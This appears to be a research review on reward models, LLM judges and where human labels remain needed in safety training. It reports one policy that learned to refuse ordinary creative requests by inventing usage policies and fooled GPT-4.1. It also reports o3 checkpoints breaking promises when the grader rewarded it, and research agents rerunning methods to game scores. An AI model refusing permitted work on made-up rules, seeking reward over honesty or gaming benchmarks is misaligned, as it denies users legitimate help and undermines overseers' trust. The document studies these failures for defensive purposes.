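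| Benchmark | Correct verdicts, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts, RRM-32B | Of these, wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Of these, wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

Across all the judges used for training, the quality of the trained policy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's share of correct verdicts, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with its share of verdicts that were correct for the right reason.

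Much of this contrast comes from RRM-32B alone. For the other six judges, the published results give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Six judges are too few to distinguish the two measures with any confidence. Still, a collapse is what a developer most needs to foresee, and plain accuracy did not indicate that the one run would collapse.

The team also trained new judges, giving them credit only when both the verdict and the reason matched. A policy trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.7 on eight tests, compared with 59.4 when the judge was trained on verdicts alone. The tests cover science, coding and general conversation, and none is a safety benchmark. On HelpSteer3, training a judge on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct verdicts with a wrong reason from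 40.0% to 46.9%.

The same method would be worth trying for safety on a gold set. A judge that marks a response safe "because it opens with an apology" is unsuitable for training, even if the response is safe.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that did not appear in any benchmark score or reward curve. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. After fine-tuning, the two kinds differed little on a fixed test set.

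Policies trained with the judges that scored immediately showed the familiar pattern of rising reward and a falling gold score. But policies trained with the reasoning judges earned both high reward and very high gold scores, so these runs succeeded by every automated measure.

The researchers then read the responses and found that one model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse. It stated that the user's request broke the usage policy, made up a policy to fit the request, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. As the judge on a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The researchers had already added a rule to the judges' instructions to discourage responses written to win a high score.

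### Counting only the errors that matter

Ranking accuracy penalizes every wrong ranking equally, but Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that many reward errors do little harm and some help.

Their argument starts from how reinforcement learning updates a policy. Training generally makes a response more likely if it scores above the policy's current average for that prompt, and less likely if it scores below. Suppose the average is 0.5, and the reward model gives the better response 0.1 and the worse one 0.3. The ranking is wrong, but training discourages both responses. If the worse response had scored 0.9, training would have encouraged it. Errors on responses that the policy rarely writes also have little effect, at least early on.

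An error in the reward can help when it steers the policy away from a mediocre response. In a simulation, the best response earned 1, a mediocre one earned 0.8 and all the others earned −1. The policy started out more likely to write the mediocre response, so training concentrated on it and then stalled. When the researchers wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 as well, the policy moved directly to the best one. Stock refusals may stall safety training in the same way if a policy settles on them before it learns to give a careful partial answer.

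Shang and colleagues turned the argument into harm-aware accuracy. With $\bar V$ for the policy's average reward on the prompt, a reward model gets credit for a pair when

$$r(\text{worse}) < \max\{r(\text{better}),\ \bar V\}$$

The measure does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scores below the average. It also does not account for how much damage the remaining errors do. The researchers also tried giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write, but this did not consistently help.

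They tested harm-aware accuracy by training four small policies with each of 13 reward models. It usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Another reward model scored the policies' quality, and its errors may partly explain the low correlations.

Harm-aware accuracy can also leave out errors that matter for safety. If a proper refusal scores 0.1 and a dangerous answer scores 0.3, the measure doesn't count the error when the average is 0.5, but training would push the policy away from both responses. The theory makes an exception for errors about the best possible response, which for a dangerous request may well be the refusal. Harm-aware accuracy needs samples from the developer's own policy, but these take little compute compared with a training run, so it is a reasonable way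 to narrow a list of candidates. A correlation below 0.4 is too weak for it to replace a trial run.

### Policies that follow the grader

A policy can also learn about the scoring process. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a random odd number, stray data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones, and the model answers 4.

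Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, addressed this by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies on invented documents written like news articles or textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The first copy should be more honest if the model aims only to do what its developers want, and the second should be more honest if the model seeks reward.

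They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a single training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then turns out to need that tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
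|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Its tendency to follow the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, where the conflict was over harmless matters such as loop style, though the amount varied by test. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against developers, with no grader involved, so the model had not simply become more suggestible. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes the same pattern on a second honesty test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

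The figures come from unfinished versions of a 2025 model, so they don't describe how the released o3 behaved. They matter here because a reward-seeking policy makes every later evaluation less reliable. If the policy detects a safety test, it may pass because it predicts that the test will reward safe behaviour, and then act differently where it predicts there is no grader.

The study doesn't test whether human labels would prevent this, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Højmark and colleagues count a reward model as a grader, and a policy can learn what a reward model trained on human labels scores highly, just as it can with an automated judge. Human raters also have predictable weaknesses. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, preferred answers with web links that didn't work.

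Human labels could still reduce the damage if they capture the developer's intentions better than a model's labels do, because following the grader would then lead to bad behaviour less often. But a policy that optimises for a high score and one that optimises for honesty would still earn the same reward on most prompts, so the labels alone can't distinguish them. Researchers could find out whether human labels help by training the same policy once on human-labelled rewards and once on AI-labelled rewards, and running the two-copy test at several points in each run.

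### Automated researchers and nearly label-free training

Some recent work automates most of the process, including the choice of training method. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that design safety training by themselves. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

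Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results of the other agents, then writes up a proposed method.
2. A monitoring model checks the code. It rejects methods that use benchmark data or get training examples from a stronger model.
3. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and rejects it if general ability has clearly dropped.
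5. The agent sees the score and tries again.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores. If a method closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another, its overall score is √(0.40 × 0.10), or 20%. If it makes no progress on one of them, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't get a high overall score by exploiting a single weak benchmark. When the researchers gave the agents only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

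When the agents used several benchmarks, the improvement did carry over to new tests. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains also appeared on larger models and in most conversations with an automated auditor that invents new situations to provoke the failure. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

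The training used almost no human labels. Around three-quarters of the methods used the target model's own responses. People still chose the failures and inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every candidate benchmark. In an earlier study, Anthropic reported that similar agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct labels, for about $18,000. Calculating that percentage still requires correct labels for comparison.

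The team also tried the approach on a much stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. The best of more than 50 attempts used only 2,400 examples and scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. This is the most striking evidence so far that a developer can do without large sets of human preference pairs. But the agent was optimising for that same audit, so the seven-point gap probably understates the real difference.

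The checks on side effects were uneven. For the larger models, the researchers rejected any method that increased over-refusal. For the small models, they tested knowledge, maths and instruction-following. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the test was too small to reject a drop of that size. Claude models did the research, monitored the code, and ran and judged the audits, so a shared blind spot could have gone unnoticed at every stage.

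Of the 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Picking the best of many noisy results is also over-optimisation, in this case against the benchmark, and the hidden benchmark is meant to detect it.

### Checks on the trained policy

During training, a developer should regularly score the policy with a separate judge that isn't used to train it. This judge should come from a different company and use separately written instructions, because closely related judges are more likely to share mistakes. If the training reward keeps rising while the independent score levels off or falls, the developer can return to a version saved before that happened. A second judge isn't enough, however, as GPT-4.1 showed by giving high scores to invented usage policies.

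Over-refusal tests would have caught that policy quickly. They should include ordinary requests, such as writing a poem, as well as harmless requests that sound alarming, since the policy had learned to refuse creative writing. The developer should put the same requests to the starting model and to each saved version. With 400 harmless requests, a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The grader should answer a narrow question, such as whether the response did what the user asked, because a persuasive excuse can mislead a grader that has to decide whether a refusal was justified.

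People also need to read some of the responses, starting with those that have the highest rewards, because a random sample can easily miss a rare trick. Suppose a new trick appears in 2% of responses, all of which rank in the top 5% by reward. A reader who looks at 50 random responses has a 36% chance of seeing no examples, whereas about 20 of 50 responses drawn from the top 5% will use the trick. People should next read the responses on which the two judges disagree most. They should see the user's request and the response, without the score or the judge's explanation, and compare the response with the starting model's response to the same request.

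## Deciding where human labels are still needed

Human labels are expensive, so a developer who uses an automated judge has to decide which preference pairs people should still label. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs and gets 1,000 wrong. It is unsure about 2,000 pairs and mislabels 600 of those (30%). It is confident about the other 8,000 and mislabels 400 (5%). If people relabel 1,000 pairs at random, they will correct about 100 mistakes. If they relabel 1,000 of the uncertain pairs, they will correct about 300. But this leaves the 400 confident mistakes, which can matter more for safety because when a judge confidently approves one kind of harm, a reward model trained on its labels learns to approve it too.

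### Predicting where a human label helps

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, built a system called HyPER that decides whether a person or a language model should label each pair. They first collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs that both crowdworkers and GPT-4 labelled. Miranda (2024), in *Hybrid preferences*, an earlier summary for the Allen Institute for AI, explains the method:

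1. The team makes many versions of the dataset, each with human labels on some pairs and GPT-4's labels on the rest.
2. They train a reward model on each version and record its RewardBench score.
3. They fit a quadratic regression that predicts the score from the kinds of pairs people labelled, such as how many had long prompts or two similar responses.
4. They use the regression to predict scores for new mixtures without training on them, and pick the best.

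Reward models trained on the chosen mixtures of human and AI labels scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on human labels alone or AI labels alone. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat the fully human-labeled version. The models trained on mixtures also did 2% to 3% better when they had to pick the best of several responses.

Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate safety concern, which Miranda's team defined by how much discomfort the user's instruction causes. The team suggests that people add little on simple examples, and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for a model. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions probably needs no human labeller, but a question about painkiller doses from someone who sounds unhappy might need one.

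The regression was trained to raise RewardBench scores, and the main result comes from the same benchmark, whose safety section mostly rewards refusals. The other tests only select among existing responses, without training a policy. GPT-4 is also old, and a stronger labeller would probably need human labels on fewer prompts.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct way to find doubtful labels. A language model labels every pair of responses, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. If the reward model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one, the label fits the general pattern and they keep it. If the gap is small or somewhat negative, a person relabels the pair. If it is strongly negative, the method reverses the label automatically. After several rounds on Anthropic's preference data and on Reddit summaries, the labels were about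 as accurate as a fully human-labeled set, with 6% to 7% of the human work.

This method relies on the general pattern in the labels being right. If the labelling model rates refusals higher almost everywhere, the few pairs where it correctly rated a careful answer higher will look like mistakes, and the method may reverse those labels without anyone reading the pairs. People check less than 0.1% of the data where the labels and the reward model agree.

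Methods that choose the most informative comparisons have a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues show that under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in a comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a person prefers the first response. This is 0.25 for an even choice and about 0.05 when *p* is 95%, so an even choice provides roughly five times as much information, other things being equal. But the developer has to estimate *p* with the current reward model. If that model is confidently wrong about a comparison, the estimated information will be low, and the developer may not pay for the human label that would reveal the mistake.

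### Correcting many cheap labels with a few good ones

Simply adding human labels to a large set of AI labels does little to remove a bias. With 1,000 human labels and 99,000 AI labels that favour long responses, people supply 1% of the training signal. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias instead. The AI labels the same pairs as the people, and the training loss becomes

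$$L = L_{\text{AI}}(\text{AI-labelled pairs}) - \big[L_{\text{AI}}(\text{human-labelled pairs}) - L_{\text{human}}(\text{human-labelled pairs})\big]$$

The bracket estimates how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones, and the formula subtracts that change. If a different model wrote the human-labelled responses, the method also gives more weight to those that the current model is likely to write.

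Under one theoretical model, the part of the error that depends on human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is how often the AI disagrees with people and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement halves the number of human labels needed to keep this part of the error the same.

Xia and colleagues tested the method by flipping 40% of the labels in a dataset and restoring the correct labels on a fifth of the pairs. In writing positive film reviews, the policy beat its starting model 93.3% of the time, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training on the mixed labels and 96.1% with every label correct. The flips were random, so the test is weak evidence of how the method would handle a labeller that always makes the same mistake. GPT-4o mini also stood in for the human labellers on this task.

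A correction based on few human labels can itself be very noisy. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore apply only part of it. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight on the correction is

$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

Here *B* is the size of the AI labels' bias, *S* is the variation in the human signal that the AI labels can't explain, and *n* is the number of human labels in each training step. With invented values of 0.01 for *B*² and 1 for *S*, the weight is 50% with 100 human labels and 91% with 1,000.

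In one experiment, 5% of the pairs had human labels and a weaker reward model labelled the rest. These are the accuracies of the resulting reward models on held-out pairs:

| Labeller's agreement with people | Human labels only | Human and AI labels pooled | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 71% |

Pooling human and AI labels did worse than using human labels alone when the AI labeller was weak enough. In the last row, the labeller agrees with people half the time, so its labels should provide almost no information, yet ABC-Align still gained five points. Some of its advantage may therefore come from steadier training rather than from the AI labels.

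Neither method is supported by a safety result, and partial correction is risky for rare harms because *B* is an average over all the training data. If the labeller fails on a kind of harm that appears in one pair in 500, *B* may be tiny, and the method will rely mostly on the AI labels.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, did test safety after training. Their method works on single responses labelled good or bad, and it allows some responses to be harder to label than others. A small model estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that a good response has a "bad" label, and ν, the chance that a bad response has a "good" label. It learns these rates by making the corrected labels resemble a small set of clean labels on similar responses. With *r* as 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", the corrected label is

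$$\frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}$$

If 10% of truly good responses are mislabeled "bad" (μ = 0.1) and 30% of truly bad ones are mislabeled "good" (ν = 0.3), the correction changes a "good" label to 1.17 and a "bad" label to −0.5. A truly good response gets 1.17 90% of the time and −0.5 the other 10%, which averages to 1. The reward model's training loss uses the same two rates to cancel labeling errors on average.

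Researchers kept 5% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF clean and added simulated errors to the rest. They trained reward models on this data, then used those models to train two policies. Higher scores indicate greater safety. TrainRef is the strongest competing method they tested.

| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No correction | 0.665 | 0.287 | 0.595 |
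| Qwen3-8B | TrainRef | 0.749 | 0.443 | 0.678 |
| Qwen3-8B | CleanRM | 0.794 | 0.515 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No correction | 0.522 | 0.399 | 0.463 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TrainRef | 0.667 | 0.559 | 0.540 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CleanRM | 0.696 | 0.582 | 0.575 |

CleanRM gave the safest policy in all six comparisons. But the scores don't measure over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from policies that refuse more. The comparison also has no policy trained on fully clean labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage CleanRM repairs.

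The formula fails if a judge labels every dangerous story "good". For stories, μ is then 0 and ν is 1, so the formula divides by zero. The judge's labels contain no information about which stories are dangerous, so people have to label them.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

A developer can also let the judge decide most cases and send the doubtful ones to a person. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold that limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. Its judge checks whether answers are correct. The study marked uncertain cases for human review but did not carry out that review. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) sends uncertain pairs to a stronger model instead of a person, which is cheaper but doesn't catch errors that both models make.

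*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random spot checks to address confident mistakes. A person reviews every verdict whose confidence is below a threshold, and a small random share of those above it. The aim is to keep the share of mistakes that escape review below a chosen level.

The threshold moves whenever a reviewer finds a mistake. Suppose the target is 10%, people spot-check 5% of the confident verdicts, and the step size is 0.01. A mistake in the low-confidence group lowers the threshold by 0.001. A mistake in a spot check raises it by 0.17, because each mistake found there represents about 20 that nobody checked. People then review many more verdicts until the threshold gradually falls again.

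The guarantee holds even if the responses change over time or someone is trying to fool the judge, but it is weak when mistakes are rare. With these settings, the expected share that escapes is within 120/*n* of the target, where *n* is the expected number of mistakes. At 1,200 mistakes, the share could still be as high as 20%, and the margin only falls to one percentage point at 12,000. The method also assumes that the reviewers are always right and counts every mistake equally, so passing a rude reply counts as much as passing instructions for a weapon.

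Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on tasks that included screening harmful requests, and the methods needed fewer human reviews than the baselines. In safety training, the same methods could select which of the judge's scores people should check before the policy learns from them.

### Auditing the judge with numbers

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can estimate how many responses are really unsafe. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the relationship between the share of responses the judge flags, *p*, and the true unsafe rate, θ:

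$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

$q_1$ is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches, and $q_0$ is the share of safe ones that it passes. The formula applies CleanRM's correction to a whole sample. If the judge catches 80% of unsafe responses, passes 95% of safe ones and flags 6% overall, the estimated share of unsafe responses is (0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 responses, the judge flags 600, of which about 107 are unsafe. It also passes about 27 unsafe responses.

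The estimate is very sensitive to $q_0$. It falls to zero if $q_0$ is 94% and doubles to 2.6% if $q_0$ is 96%. Even a gold set with 1,000 safe responses leaves a margin of error of about 1.4 points on $q_0$, so the developer could not rule out a true rate of zero or of 3%.

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two rates separately. People label a random sample, and the developer subtracts the average difference between the judge's labels and theirs from the judge's overall flag rate. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for it. In this example, with 500 human labels, the study's variance formula gives the corrected estimate a margin of error of about two points, compared with about one point for the human labels alone. The judge's false alarms far outnumber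 the real violations, so including its verdicts adds more noise than it removes.

Having people read a random sample of the responses the judge passed is often more useful. If they read 300 and find none unsafe, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of passed responses are unsafe. If exactly 1% were unsafe, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A 1% limit means the judge could have missed up to 94 unsafe responses among the 9,400 it passed, almost as many as the 107 it caught. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would need to read about 3,000 passed responses and find none unsafe.

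Both calculations can fail if the responses change. Suppose further training leads the policy to write dangerous answers as stories, and the judge now catches only 20% of unsafe responses. If the true unsafe rate rises to 6.7%, the judge still flags 6% of responses (0.067 × 0.20 + 0.933 × 0.05), and the formula still gives an unsafe rate of 1.3%. About 5.7% of the responses the judge passes are now unsafe, but the earlier sample of 300 doesn't reflect this change because it came from the old policy. A developer therefore needs fresh human labels after each substantial round of training, including labels for some of the responses the judge passes.

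### What developers say they do

OpenAI has used models to score safety since GPT-4. It still pays contractors to rate responses, but it is unclear how much of that work goes into safety training.

Anthropic pioneered AI labels for harmlessness and has confirmed that it uses human review. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how much of the models' safety behaviour comes from human labels.

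In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the two models had very low over-refusal, but also gave some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm and had room for improvement in some areas of child safety. The company dealt with these problems largely by changing the standing instructions for its website's chatbot, and said it was working on them in training for future models. A developer would have good reason to pay for careful human labels on these sensitive subjects.

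Some makers of open models disclose more about where their labels come from. GPT-4o labelled the Allen Institute's Tulu preference pairs, while Skywork AI combined human and AI labelling. Both approaches are in use, but these examples don't show which one the largest developers rely on for safety.

### The case for keeping people, and the replies

People are still needed partly because new kinds of harm appear. An automated judge applies existing rules, so it may pass a response that breaks none of them but would alarm a reader. For example, a chatbot could slowly encourage a user to cut off their friends without writing a single forbidden sentence. Human labellers can miss this too if they only fill in a form with fixed categories. To find new harms, a developer has to let some people read whole conversations and report anything that worries them, then add what they find to the rules and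 the gold set.

Human labels are also still needed in specialist fields. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that model ratings may replace human ones when the stakes are low and the quality being measured is well defined, but that expert ratings remain the standard for safety and mental health. Experts are scarce, however, and psychiatrists have failed to agree on what counts as an appropriate reply. Neither a model judge nor more crowd workers can resolve that disagreement, which is a reason to record it and have the experts settle the rules for difficult cases.

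Liu and colleagues point out that a developer has to choose whether the policy should follow average preferences, those of a particular group, or a compromise between groups. More accurate labels can't settle this choice. With an automated judge, much of the choice falls to whoever wrote its instructions and trained the model behind it, and the people affected have no say.

Ordinary human labelling is a weak answer to concerns about legitimacy. At one stage, a small group of crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's early labels, and nobody had chosen them to represent the public. Published rules are easier to criticise than thousands of private judgements. It probably makes more sense to involve a broad range of people in writing the rules and labelling disputed cases than to hire more contractors to compare responses.

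AI labels cost far less than human labels and are more consistent. OpenAI tuned its grader with only 518 labelled responses. When a rule changes, human labellers need new training and may still interpret it differently. But a consistent AI judge also repeats its mistakes, so some of the money saved should be spent on checking it.

Safety labelling also exposes people to disturbing material. Anthropic's early workers had to provoke harmful replies. A judge can take over the graphic, clear-cut cases, where a human label probably adds least. Auditing the responses that a judge passes also exposes people to less harmful material, because in the example above only about one in 350 of those responses is unsafe, compared with about one in six of the flagged ones. Some people will still have to read the worst material to build the gold set, but a developer can limit the harm by keeping that set small,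 rotating the work and letting labellers skip items.
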